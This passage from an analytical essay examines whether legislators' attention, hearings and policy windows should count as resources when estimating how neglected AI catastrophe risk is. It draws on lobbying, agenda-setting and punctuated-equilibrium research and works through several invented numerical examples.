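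The paper presents a theory and eleven hypotheses for others to test. The theory is supported by its ability to explain patterns that were hard to explain with earlier theories, such as why think tanks with no campaign money get access to legislators. The paper also accepts that lobbyists try to change minds when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but says these conditions seldom occur together.

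According to the theory, an outsider concerned about AI catastrophe can pay for analysis, draft text, head counts and the other work of a congressional aide, but money can't supply a legislator's right to introduce a bill, her contacts, her standing with colleagues or her own effort. If no legislator cares about the problem, the outsider has nobody to subsidise. The same grant achieves more with a committee chair, who controls an agenda and has professional staff, than with an ordinary member.

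Hall and Miler (2008) extend the argument to legislators' attempts to influence agencies, which members have little capacity and weak incentives to make. They add that a legislator's own time is hard to replace because stepping in takes time and effort, so the agency sees it as a sign that investigations or sanctions could follow. A think tank's letter making the same points would not signal this, however good its analysis.

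Whether a donor or worker can supply more attention therefore depends on whose attention it is. An hour of an aide's work is much like an hour of a lobbyist's, and money can buy both through salaries. A donor can't buy a legislator's own hours and can only hope to attract them.

### Lobbying expenditure as a price

An estimator who wants to count those hours needs a price for them, and might base it on lobbying spending. Hall and Deardorff put spending on lobbying Congress at over a billion dollars a year in the mid-2000s. A billion dollars spread over 535 members is about $1.9 million each, or about $620 an hour if a member works 3,000 hours a year. At that rate, a two-hour hearing with 20 members present would be worth about $25,000. One such hearing every week for a year would come to $1.3 million, which would hardly change a total of $100 million.

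That price is a poor measure of the value of legislators' time. If it were right, whether to count attention would matter very little. The billion dollars pays lobbyists and researchers, not legislators, so it measures the cost of the help rather than the value of the time that members add to it. In the table above, the lobbyist spends ten hours on both the simple grant and the matching grant to the mildly interested office, but AI gains one hour in the first case and ten in the second. Money also doesn't always flow from people who want attention to people who can give it. Legislative offices often telephone like-minded lobbyists to ask for help, which makes the legislator look more like the customer.

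The price of officials' time also varies too much to serve as a standard rate. Think tanks and public interest groups spend far less than trade associations but still get hearings and meetings, because their information is useful and people trust it. Valuing time by lobbying totals would make an hour given to a think tank appear less valuable than the same hour given to an industry.

Campaign contributions look more like a payment to the legislator. Hall and an earlier co-author, Frank Wayman, argued that they buy time from friendly members, but Hall and Deardorff doubt this in the 2006 paper. The median contribution from a political action committee, a body that collects money for candidates, was well under $1,000, and legislators received thousands of contributions in each election cycle. Giving an hour to each of 3,000 contributors would take a full working year. Thomas Stratmann's study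 of farm votes found that committees increased their contributions by only $180 for a vote in 1985 and $130 in 1990, which suggests that legislators got almost nothing for their votes. Serlin and You (2026) likewise write that the view of trade lobbying as an exchange of favours fits poorly with a large body of evidence on how lobbyists work.

In the subsidy model, the value of a legislator's time is the progress on other issues that she gives up. This is the right way to value a scarce input, but the value is in units of progress on issues such as drug pricing or farm policy, and it differs from one legislator to the next. To express it in dollars, an estimator would have to estimate the value of what each legislator would otherwise have done.

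### Paid working time and agenda space

Officials' attention includes paid working time, which an estimate has to treat differently from the rest because it overlaps with spending, as researchers' time does. If a government AI institute has a budget of $30 million, that figure already includes the pay of its staff who work on catastrophic risk.

The usual totals miss some paid time. A trade official may spend a tenth of the year on AI exports with military uses, or an aide may read reports on AI along with everything else, and their salaries appear in budgets that nobody associates with the problem. If they were deliberately working on the risk, the total should include the matching fraction of their pay. The $40,000 of congressional staff time spent reading the institute's report belongs in the total on the same condition. These additions only correct the spending figure, so they don't require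 a new category.

The other scarce input is agenda space, such as a hearing slot or an hour of floor time. A committee pays its clerks and members the same whether a hearing is about AI or drug prices, so when AI gets the slot, the accounts omit the value of the hearing it displaced. Zhu, whose study of public concern also discusses policymakers, makes a related distinction between the attention of individual policymakers and the priorities they eventually agree on. Zhu suggests measuring those priorities by budgets, which are already counted as spending.

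Agenda space also responds to money differently than working time does. A government that wants more work on AI risk can hire more people at roughly known salaries, but it can't add days to the week. It could hold longer sessions, as the Danish councils may have done, though nobody has worked out how many extra hours a given sum would produce.

Legislative agenda space is limited and is missing from the total resources counted in neglectedness estimates. However, there is no known rate for converting it into money, and only people inside the legislature can supply it. For example, a committee chair can add a hearing, and majority party leaders can schedule floor time.

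## Policy windows and attention as an enabling condition

Outsiders can't add a hearing slot or an hour of floor time, but they can prepare for when an insider does. John Kingdon built a theory of agenda-setting around this kind of preparation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on about 240 interviews on federal health and transport policy in the United States. His theory is the main support for treating attention as an enabling condition.

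### Streams and windows

Kingdon started from a model of decision-making in universities by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In that model, people with favourite solutions look for problems to attach them to, and an organisation's decisions depend largely on which problems, solutions and people turn up at the same time. Kingdon saw something similar in Washington and described it as three streams that flow mostly independently:

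- The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to regard as problems, perhaps because of a bad statistic or a disaster.
- The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists circulate, criticise and recombine. The survivors are usually workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists.
- The politics stream contains election results, the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

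A change in the problem or politics stream can open a policy window, a short period in which advocates may be able to join the problem, policy and politics streams. Disasters are the most visible cause. Thomas Birkland, who studied their effects on policy in the 1990s, narrowed "focusing event" to mean a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time, so insiders cannot define the problem before others hear of it.

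Other windows open on a schedule, such as when a budget is due or a law will expire unless Congress renews it. Using Canadian data, Michael Howlett found that routine windows after events such as elections were far more common than random ones (described in Cairney and Jones 2016, *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*). Donors can therefore plan for many windows, although a window for dealing with catastrophic risk may be more likely to follow an accident than an election.

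Commons Library, a collection of material for campaigners, lists several reasons why policy windows close, taken from a summary of Kingdon's book. The problem may seem fixed, or people may stop expecting progress. A crisis may pass, an important official may leave, or no single proposal may emerge. Anyone who misses a window must, in Kingdon's words, "bide their time" until the next one (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*).

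Kingdon also separates the agenda from the alternatives, which are the options that officials seriously consider for a subject. Presidents, leading members of Congress and other visible people have the most influence over the agenda, while academics, career officials, congressional staff and other specialists have more influence over the alternatives. An accident might put AI catastrophe on the agenda within a week, but whether Congress then considers licensing, liability or compulsory testing depends on what specialists have already worked out. Donors can fund much of that specialist work, but they can't pay a president to take an interest in the subject.

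### What the entrepreneur spends

Policy entrepreneurs, who may work inside or outside government, try to join the streams. Kingdon defines them by their willingness to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return". He compares them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Time and money meet the earlier tests for inputs because they run out and the entrepreneur supplies them. Reputation also runs out, though nobody could enter it in a budget. A window gives entrepreneurs an occasion to use these resources, but they don't own the window.

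Entrepreneurs can sometimes do more than the surfing comparison suggests. Signé writes that windows open through internal means, such as the work of entrepreneurs, as well as through crises. Cairney and Jones cite three studies suggesting that an entrepreneur can achieve more in local or regional government than in national government. Cairney's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017) argues that entrepreneurs can move the streams in small political systems. Attention from a city council may therefore be largely a result of advocacy, while advocates mostly have to wait for attention from Congress.

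Entrepreneurs can also use up a window. If Congress passes a weak law and considers the problem fixed, groups with stronger proposals lose their chance. The same can happen if five groups push rival bills and none gains enough support. An estimator should then lower the expected value of a sixth bill, perhaps sharply, but doesn't need to add legislators' attention to the money spent. The rival bills crowd the window, and the total already includes the cost of drafting and promoting them.

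### Preparing before a window opens

Cairney and Jones emphasise that the streams move at different speeds. Attention can shift from one problem to another almost overnight, while a workable proposal takes a long time to develop and win acceptance from other specialists. Cairney concludes that once attention has arrived, it's too late to produce a new solution.

An invented example shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose that a good AI safety bill takes two years and $1 million to draft, and $100,000 a year to keep up to date. Each year there is a 10% chance that a window opens, and it closes within months. If the draft is ready, it has a 20% chance of becoming law during a window, or 30% if its supporters spend another $1 million on a campaign. Without a campaign, the draft then has a 2% chance of becoming law each year, or about 18% over ten years. Drafting and updating it cost at most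 $2 million over that time, so each million spent on preparation raises the chance of passage by about nine percentage points.

| Situation | No draft exists | A draft is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | $1 million of preparation adds about 9 points over ten years | $1 million of campaigning adds nothing |
| Window open | $1 million of drafting or campaigning adds nothing in this window | $1 million of campaigning adds 10 points |

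In this example, a window raises the value of campaigning from zero to ten points if a draft is ready, and has no effect otherwise. So the multiplier A(a), the effect of attention on the productivity of money, can't be the same for every kind of spending. An estimator has to know which proposals exist before deciding how much difference a hearing makes. Preparation in a quiet year is worth nearly as much as campaigning during a window, but its estimated value would be zero if only results within the year were counted.

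This result depends heavily on the draft staying useful for ten years. If AI changed so fast that the draft was useless after three, its chance of becoming law would be about 6%, and each million spent on preparation would buy between four and five points. More frequent windows would raise the value again. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, think that governments increasingly make policy while extraordinary events threaten basic social values, which would make preparation a better investment than it used to be.

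Aviation security offers some evidence that political attention can make later policy easier to adopt, even when it produces little law at the time. The American government adopted new measures unusually quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Birkland's work suggests that the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 helped, because people had already debated many of the ideas. A neglectedness estimate based only on 2001 would have left out the earlier attention and the work that went with it, though both made the response faster.

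### Karnofsky's policy review

Karnofsky, in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, sorted causes for GiveWell Labs by whether they stood out for tractability, importance or lack of crowding. Tractability included open windows, by which he meant changes in the political landscape that could make an issue unusually open to reform for several years. Kingdon's windows are much shorter. Karnofsky thought it inappropriate to pay much attention to what was in the news or before Congress at the time, because GiveWell Labs meant to commit to causes for years.

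Karnofsky's best example was criminal justice reform. People on the left had long argued on humanitarian grounds for putting fewer people in prison. The new factors were historically high imprisonment, falling crime, strained state budgets, and more conservatives who wanted fewer prisoners if this could be done safely. Karnofsky also found many promising approaches that lacked funding. This supports the condition view, since political change raised the value of a grant and he asked separately how much funding already existed. Because he expected the window to last for years, a new funder could still pay for research and drafting after it opened, which Kingdon's brief windows would seldom allow.

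Karnofsky judged marijuana policy similarly. Public opinion had shifted over about 15 years and states were changing their laws, yet he saw plenty of room for funding work on how to design good regulation. The politics had moved faster than the development of policy alternatives. In health care, he saw some opportunity to influence how the system changed after the Affordable Care Act of 2010, but considered the area too crowded, partly because one of the largest American foundations had made it a priority. He judged an area's openness to change separately from how crowded it was, as the condition view requires.

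Same-sex marriage fits this pattern less well. Opinion was moving quickly in its favour, which should have multiplied the value of the next grant. But the people Karnofsky consulted often said that the campaign was in its "endgame" and that another major funder would make little difference. Favourable opinion seems to have substituted for money, because it had already achieved much of what a grant might have. Counting hearings as a resource would be a poor way to record this, since the next dollar was worth less because so little of the problem remained. The logarithmic curve never reaches a point where the problem is solved, so an estimator has to account for this separately, by lowering solvability or by measuring only the part still to be won.

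Immigration is the clearest case against treating attention as an enabling condition rather than a resource. Karnofsky was interested in letting more people move from poor to rich countries for work, and noted that the humanitarian benefits received little discussion. But he also called the subject "crowded" in another sense, because American immigration policy was highly salient and contested, and philanthropists and businesses were already involved. Their money belongs in a count of resources, but calling the cause crowded because it is salient means counting public and political attention as well.

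Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* defines crowdedness as how much of the existing advocacy is pushing for similar goals, but the first of its three questions about crowdedness is whether the area gets a lot of attention. The definition and the question give different answers for immigration, where much of the attention was hostile and the debate centred on undocumented immigrants already in the country. By the definition, that attention shouldn't count towards crowdedness. Its effect is reflected instead in his remark that the obstacles to change might be extremely strong, which is a judgement about solvability.

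Karnofsky wrote that tractability can't be fully assessed apart from crowdedness, and he reserved "unusually intractable" for highly crowded causes at a stalemate. He also relied largely on impressions from conversations with generalists. His treatment of policy windows is therefore a useful example of how a funder reasons about them, but weak evidence about the effects of attention.

He expected surveillance to become crowded after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. This is compatible with the condition view, because attention can attract new funders to an area, and an estimator can count their money when it arrives.

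### Giving tractability less weight

Coefficient Giving puts somewhat less weight on tractability than it did in its early years. It has found tractability hard to judge over the medium term, because a cause that looks hopeless in year two may be open to change in year five. It cites its early funding of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more housing and later won major reforms in New York and California. Karnofsky's review had listed zoning reform as having very little advocacy and ranked it below criminal justice reform.

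One success that the funder picked can't show how often early funding succeeds. A fair test would also count the causes a funder supported for years without a window ever opening. The reasoning is still sound, and it fits the drafting example, where most of the value of preparation came from windows that nobody could yet foresee.

If attention counts as part of solvability, giving solvability less weight should make an estimate respond less to a sudden burst of hearings. In the earlier example, spending doubled and attention tripled the productivity of each dollar, so the value of the next million rose from 0.010 to 0.015. Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much it reduced the weight. If an estimator halved the weight on the logarithmic scale, the factor of three would shrink to about 1.7 and the next million would be worth 0.0087, slightly less than before the attention arrived. The same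 hearings could therefore make the problem look like a better or worse use of money, depending on how much the estimator trusts judgements about political conditions.

### How well the theory holds up

Researchers often cite Kingdon's theory but have seldom tested it. A review led by Michael Jones found that only 311 of the 1,933 publications citing the theory since 2000 had applied it. Of those 311, 88% were qualitative and 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then examined 41 articles, drawn mainly from a list that a leading scholar of the theory had chosen to show its promise. Even in this favourable sample, they found that only three articles tested hypotheses and that the case studies were isolated and hard to compare. An estimator can therefore use the theory to decide which conditions to look for, but not to set a value for A.

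People often recognise policy windows only afterwards. A researcher who starts with a law that passed and looks back for the moment when problem, proposal and politics came together will nearly always find one. Cairney and Jones mention studies of Burkina Faso and India in which the three did not come together, but such cases are rare in the literature. An estimator has no such hindsight and should rely on signs that are visible beforehand, such as an expiring law, a finished draft or a committee chair who has promised a vote. Kingdon accepted that participants can misjudge whether a window is open.

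The independence of the streams is also doubtful. Robinson and Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found the same people working on both the problem and the solutions. If the groups that draft proposals also draw attention to the problem, money already counted in the total paid for some of that attention, and it is a mistake to treat that part as an outside condition.

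Howlett, McConnell and Perl object to the form of the theory. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, they warn that people who mistake a metaphor for a model will find it harder to develop testable theories. The theory's defenders have partly accepted this criticism. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge that researchers have shared its vocabulary more than its definitions, and try to supply definitions that different studies can use. Cairney and Jones defend its basic ideas, such as competition for limited attention and choice under uncertainty, because these ideas apply in almost any political system. That defence reasonably supports the claim that preparation matters, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how much it matters.

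There is also evidence that attention can help change policy without a finished proposal. Cairney and Jones point to several studies in which governments adopted a vague solution that someone else, perhaps at another level of government, then had to work out in detail. The European Union's AI Act looks like a partial example. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. EU governments had begun to discuss such rules before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought much more attention to the subject, and the law that passed in 2024 included them. It left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Legislators could add the new rules to an existing bill, as Kingdon would expect, but a good deal of the specialist work came after the policy window. A donor who had stopped funding that work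 once the law passed would have missed a useful opportunity.

Preparation matters less in Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which long stable periods end in abrupt change, than in Kingdon's account. Kingdon expects specialists to spend years softening up a proposal before officials will accept it. Cairney and Jones explain that, for Baumgartner and Jones, a large rush of attention can move an issue to a venue less committed to existing policy, where a radical proposal needs much less softening. In those cases, a million dollars spent during the rush could be worth more than in the drafting example, and years of preparation could be worth less.

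## Bursts of attention and the money that follows

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. If they are right, the attention a problem gets this year is a poor guide to how much it usually gets, but it may help predict how much money the problem will receive.

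### How an issue breaks open

In quiet periods a small group of specialists controls a policy, usually the responsible agency, one or two congressional committees, and the industry or profession concerned. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. Its rules and procedures keep others out, and a favourable public image gives outsiders little reason to get involved. When someone complains, the group makes a small adjustment and the complaint dies down. This negative feedback keeps policy close to where it was.

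Nuclear power is their best-known example. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the American industry, a friendly joint committee of Congress supervised the commission, and most press coverage was favourable. From the late 1960s, dissenting scientists and environmental groups drew attention to accidents and waste, and the image of nuclear power changed from progress to danger. Its opponents then took the issue to venues the monopoly didn't control, including the courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Each venue produced more bad news, which brought in more opponents. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, after the monopoly had broken up.

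In this last phase, attention to an issue attracts more attention. Legislators who had ignored the issue take it up because their rivals are getting credit for it, and reporters cover it because other reporters do. While this positive feedback lasts, a little extra effort can have a large effect.

Such breakthroughs are hard to produce deliberately. *Ideas and Policy Change* points out that experts in a policy community tend to be strongly attached to the existing definition of an issue, which makes it difficult to reframe. Michael Givel found that tobacco policy in the American states did not change abruptly between 1990 and 2003, despite a large campaign to change it.

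### Institutional friction

Limited agenda capacity is one reason governments respond unevenly to problems. Another is institutional friction, meaning the rules of government that make change difficult. An American bill has to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these points. Pressure too weak to get it past all of them may change nothing.

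Suppose the need for a programme grows by 2% a year, but the government raises the budget only when it is 20% too low. The budget then stays flat for nine years and jumps in the tenth. Someone who looked only at the tenth year would credit the increase to any hearing held that year, though the shortfall had been growing for a decade.

Friction should therefore make policy change more abruptly the more obstacles it has to pass. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen tested this in 2003 by comparing changes at different stages of American government. Changes in elections and congressional hearings were less extreme than changes in budgets, which come at the end of the process. So legislators' attention can shift fairly freely while spending stays the same.

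### The shape of budget changes

Budgets are the best place to look for this pattern because governments have long recorded them in comparable units. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) calculated the year-to-year percentage change in each category of spending in Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they then looked at how often changes of each size occurred.

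If many small, independent influences pushed budgets up and down, the changes would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Real budgets have more tiny changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would, and fewer in between. The invented example below illustrates this. In the second column, nine out of ten changes come from a calm process with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the tenth comes from a turbulent one with a standard deviation of 20. The bell curve in the third column has the same overall spread.

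| Size of yearly change, up or down | Calm and turbulent years, per 1,000 changes | Bell curve with the same spread, per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 239 | 115 |
| Between 5 and 15 points | 121 | 440 |
| Over 25 points | 21 | 0.3 |

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues fitted a power function, in which the frequency of a change falls by a constant factor each time its size doubles. For example, changes above 40% might be a quarter as common as changes above 20%. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would be about 1/700 as common. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Increases were more punctuated than cuts in most countries, and local governments were less punctuated than national ones. The last result fits the friction account, since a town council usually has fewer points where someone can block a budget.

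The exact formula is less certain than the general shape. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that political scientists have often tested for power laws without enough rigour, and that the usual plots can mislead. Two of the three also worked on the 2009 paper. Someone estimating neglectedness doesn't need the exact formula, only the finding that very large changes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

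A large budget change also doesn't prove that attention caused it. *Explaining Punctuations* (2013), a conference paper, uses American federal and state data to work out how much each of several possible sources explains such changes. Over the longest period, the causes look mostly external. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, examined American government spending from 1791 to 2010. They found three periods of exponential growth, the pattern produced when each budget is last year's plus a fixed percentage. Wars or economic collapse, which no advocacy group could have caused, separated these periods.

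### Whether attention brings money

Several researchers, including Peter Mortensen in a 2009 study of the United States, have looked for a direct link between attention and spending. Such a link is hard to detect because attention doesn't imply support, so a simple count of hearings might show no effect on spending even if every hearing affected it.

Party manifestos avoid some of this difficulty, because parties mostly write about things they want to do. *Government ideology and party priorities* compares spending in Italy from 1948 to 2009 with the space that governing parties gave each subject in their manifestos. Changes in priorities were associated with changes in spending on welfare and defence, but not on education or public order. The article also reports that when Christian Breunig compared Denmark, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, shifts in manifesto attention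 explained most of the large spending increases and cuts, and whether a government was left-wing or right-wing mattered little.

For the United States, Ian Budge and Richard Hofferbert concluded in 1990 that most federal spending priorities since the war had followed the emphases of earlier party platforms. *Searching for Election Effects in US Policymaking and Spending* casts more doubt on whether parties carry out their priorities. In all this work, some of the link between emphasis and spending may run the other way, because a party that already plans to spend more on defence will probably write more about it.

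Evidence about manifestos also may not apply to hearings. The theory requires that attention start the shift from stability to rapid change, but more than 25 years after Baumgartner and Jones's first book, *Negative feedback, political attention, and public policy* (2019) still described this as a question that nobody had examined systematically. An estimator should treat the link between hearings and money as plausible but of unknown size.

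Attention in one legislature may also spread to others. In *Policy Attention in State and Nation*, Baumgartner, Virginia Gray and David Lowery found that congressional hearings on a subject affected how many bills state legislators introduced on it soon afterwards, though the strength of the effect varied by subject. Most bills never become law, so this is evidence about agendas more than results.

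Even when attention produces a law, the money to run it may not follow. Fifteen European countries changed their social policies in about a quarter of the years between 1990 and 2020, but only 45% of those changes came with above-average growth in the social budget. The extra money per new policy was larger when the parties as a whole gave welfare more space in their manifestos, and smaller when the government was likely to lose the next election, presumably because ministers who expect to lose office have little reason to care how well a new programme works.

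Two details make this discouraging for anyone hoping that attention to AI risk will bring funding to regulate it. First, the link disappeared when researchers measured attention by what citizens told pollsters instead of by what parties wrote. Second, the link didn't hold for environmental policy, where ordinary people can't easily tell whether an agency is doing its job. Environmental budgets instead grew more in countries with more environmental organisations per person. Safety testing of AI models resembles controlling industrial emissions more than paying child benefit, because voters would rarely notice if it were done badly. So a law on AI catastrophe might depend for its funding more on outside watchdogs than on the attention that produced it.

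### Returns near a threshold

Friction seems to undermine the logarithmic law behind the neglectedness factor. If a campaign achieves nothing until it has enough support to overcome every obstacle, early dollars look worthless and the dollar that reaches that threshold looks extremely valuable. Returns would increase up to the threshold and then drop to zero.

That would be true if people knew where the threshold was. Usually they don't, and then expected returns are often still roughly logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt argues. Suppose funders have spent $200 million on getting a law passed, and know only that the total needed is between $200 million and $10 billion. Suppose also that equal proportional increases in spending within that range are equally likely to reach the threshold. The next million then has about a 0.13% chance of being enough. If they spend another $50 million without success,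 the chance for the million after that falls to about 0.11%, so returns diminish even though the law either passes or doesn't.

Now suppose a committee chair promises a vote, and funders can tell that the total needed is no more than $300 million, with every amount up to that equally likely. The next million has a 1% chance of success. If another $50 million is spent without success, the million after that has a 2% chance. Returns now increase with spending, and the next dollar is worth about eight times as much as before the promise.

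In this example, the funders' knowledge of the threshold changed, and so did the threshold itself if the chair's support made the law easier to pass. In both cases attention raised the value of money, as the condition view predicts, but only because it came from someone who could schedule a vote. A hearing called by a member without that power would leave the range almost as wide as before.

Getting attention may involve thresholds too. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) found in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* that media storms, or sudden surges in coverage of one subject, affect congressional hearings non-linearly. A steady trickle of articles may therefore do much less for an issue than the same number published within a few weeks. Dividing hearings by articles to estimate a press campaign's value would give an average that describes neither situation.

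### How long attention lasts

Congressional hearings on the coronavirus show how misleading a single year can be. Two hearings mentioned the word in 2019, and five did in January 2020 alone, a rate of 60 a year. If an estimator scored hearings the way 80,000 Hours scores money, the problem would have become almost three points less neglected in a month.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in many domestic problems goes through a cycle. Before it begins, experts worry about the problem but few others do. Then an event alarms the public, who at first believe a solution is within reach. As they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, they become discouraged, bored or frightened of the subject. Interest falls, and another issue takes over.

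Downs thought that a problem was most likely to go through this cycle when it harmed only a minority, when it resulted from arrangements that benefited many other people, and when it wasn't exciting enough to hold the public's interest. AI catastrophe fits these conditions only partly. It would harm everyone, but it hasn't happened, so few people suffer from it now. The arrangements that could produce it do benefit many people. No one knows whether it is exciting enough to hold the public's interest.

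Public demand for action can also fall because the government has acted. Wlezien argues in *The Public as Thermostat* that people who want more of a policy ask for less once they get it, as a thermostat switches off the heating when the room is warm. He tested this on American attitudes to government spending, including defence, and expected it to hold where policy is clearly defined and people care about the subject. A fall in interest can therefore mean either that people are satisfied or that they have given up, in which case more of the problem is likely to remain.

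Downs added that a problem doesn't go back to where it started after the cycle. Governments set up agencies and programmes while interest is high, and these usually survive after interest falls. Judged by a count of hearings, the problem would then seem to be getting more neglected while the new agency was spending its first full budget.

Estimators can reduce these errors by averaging attention over several years or by comparing the current year with the period before the burst. Neither method helps much during a burst, when funders are most likely to want an estimate, because nobody knows how long the burst will last.

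### Attention as a forecast

If attention is brief but the money it brings can last, attention may be more useful for predicting future resources than for measuring present ones. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort in future than they do now, but it suggests avoiding extreme neglectedness scores and considering where resources are heading as well as their current level. A burst of hearings is one of the few visible signs of where government money may go next.

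The calculation has to use the whole range of possible futures. Suppose a problem receives $200 million a year, and a burst of hearings suggests a 30% chance that spending will jump to $1 billion a year from the third year onwards. Over ten years the problem receives either $2 billion or $8.4 billion. This example assumes that returns are logarithmic and that the timing of spending within the decade doesn't matter.

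| Forecast for the decade | Total over ten years | Value of an extra dollar, compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | $2 billion | 100% |
| Certain jump | $8.4 billion | 24% |
| 30% chance of a jump, averaging the two values | $2 billion or $8.4 billion | 77% |
| 30% chance of a jump, using the average total | $3.9 billion | 51% |

The third row is correct. The extra dollar is worth its full value in seven cases out of ten and about a quarter of that in the other three, which averages 77%. Using the average total of $3.9 billion makes the problem look much more crowded than it is, because it treats a 30% chance of abundant funding as a certainty of moderately abundant funding. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the correct forecast lowers the neglectedness score by only about a quarter of a point.

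Treating attention this way avoids several of the earlier difficulties. The total stays in dollars, so nobody has to put a price on a senator's hour, and it includes only the spending that hearings make more likely, not the hearings themselves. The estimator could still double count by failing to remove the forecast money once the real money arrives. If the same hearings also raise the solvability estimate, the increase should reflect only how much more each dollar achieves in a more interested legislature.

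The 30% figure is the weak point, because punctuated equilibrium theory offers little basis for choosing it. The theory implies that most years will look like the year before and a few will look completely different, but it can't predict which ones. The European social policies at least suggest some caution, since more than half of the changes governments made came without above-average budget growth.

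Timing also matters. If government money arrives, a dollar spent on something the government would later have bought anyway loses most of its value. A dollar spent training people whom a new agency will need to hire could be worth more, because the agency would struggle to spend its budget well without them. A forecast of government funding can therefore be a reason for a donor to leave one kind of work and increase another. A single neglectedness score for the whole problem would hide this.

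### Opponents and business influence

Baumgartner and Jones distinguish two kinds of burst. In a wave of enthusiasm, people see an opportunity and government sets up institutions to promote it, as it did for nuclear power in the 1950s. A wave of criticism begins when people see a danger, and it brings in new participants who break up the arrangements the enthusiasts left behind. Both kinds could produce the same number of hearings. Intense interest in AI as a source of economic growth might leave behind an agency meant to speed the technology up, and anyone working on catastrophic risk would then have to work against that agency.

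Criticism also tends to bring in people on more than one side. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the losing side in a dispute has a reason to involve bystanders, since they may change the balance. But it can't choose which side they join. A proposal that officials would have accepted quietly may attract organised opposition once it becomes well known.

On the other hand, some proposals can't succeed quietly because business opposes them, as Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied rules on the control of companies, including hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Voters paid little attention to these rules, so politicians had little reason to learn about them and relied on the expertise of managers' organisations, which generally got the rules they wanted. Business had less influence when a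 subject became prominent, as executive pay did, because politicians then had to think about voters.

Votes in the US House of Representatives fit this argument. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) uses campaign donation records and other data to estimate what each representative's constituents wanted in particular votes. Where constituents and interest groups disagreed, representatives were more likely to side with the interest groups when other news events were distracting the public. Because those events had nothing to do with the bills, the result is better evidence that attention itself matters than a comparison of famous and obscure votes would be. The finding is about public attention, though, so a hearing that nobody watches might not have the same effect.

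So the value of attention depends on who opposes the work. A donor might have to apply a multiplier above 1 to a burst of attention for work on a rule that an industry is blocking, but a multiplier below 1 to the same burst for work on technical standards that companies would accept quietly.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. On about 60% of the issues, policy didn't change at all. The two sides' resources explained very little about which side won. One reason was that rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, so the difference between the sides was smaller than the difference between individual groups. Baumgartner and his colleagues also thought that existing policy already reflected the advantages of the wealthy,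 so a count of recent wins would miss much of what money had bought in the past.

This makes opponents' budgets a poor guide to how hard a problem is, and gives no reason to add them to the neglectedness total. Suppose advocates of an AI safety law spend $20 million a year and its opponents spend $100 million. Adding the two makes the problem look six times as crowded, though five-sixths of the money is spent trying to stop the work. Opposing money, including political spending by AI companies, belongs in the solvability judgement. The estimator should lower solvability by the amount the opposition is likely to reduce the chance of success. Judging by the 98 issues, that reduction may be much smaller than the opposition's share of the spending.

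## Attention as a result of advocacy

Legislators' attention to a problem comes partly from events such as accidents and partly from paid advocacy. As in the earlier example of $10 million spent on briefings, an estimator who has counted the advocates' budgets shouldn't also add the attention they won.

### Where awareness comes in a programme

Evaluators of charities and government programmes usually describe each one as a sequence called a logic model. Inputs such as money and staff support activities, activities produce outputs, and outputs should lead to outcomes. The W. K. Kellogg Foundation's guide, a standard text for American charities, uses "outcomes" to mean changes in people's knowledge, behaviour or circumstances.

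In a campaign on AI risk, salaries are an input, briefing legislators is an activity, and the number of briefings is an output. A legislator's new awareness of the risk is the first outcome. Her public support, a debate and a law would be later outcomes. Evaluators who specialise in advocacy often divide the outcomes further, into awareness, the will to act, and action. They treat a legislator's attention as an outcome several steps after the money, rather than as another input.

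Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, doubt that advocacy follows such a neat sequence. Opponents adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time, and a campaign can go years without a result before it suddenly wins. Instead of scoring each campaign, Teles and Schmitt recommend using trained judgement to assess an organisation's skill and adaptability over many years. Their objection is a serious one if the goal is to predict how many briefings it takes to pass a law. It matters less for a neglectedness estimate, which only requires knowing whether the money produced the attention.

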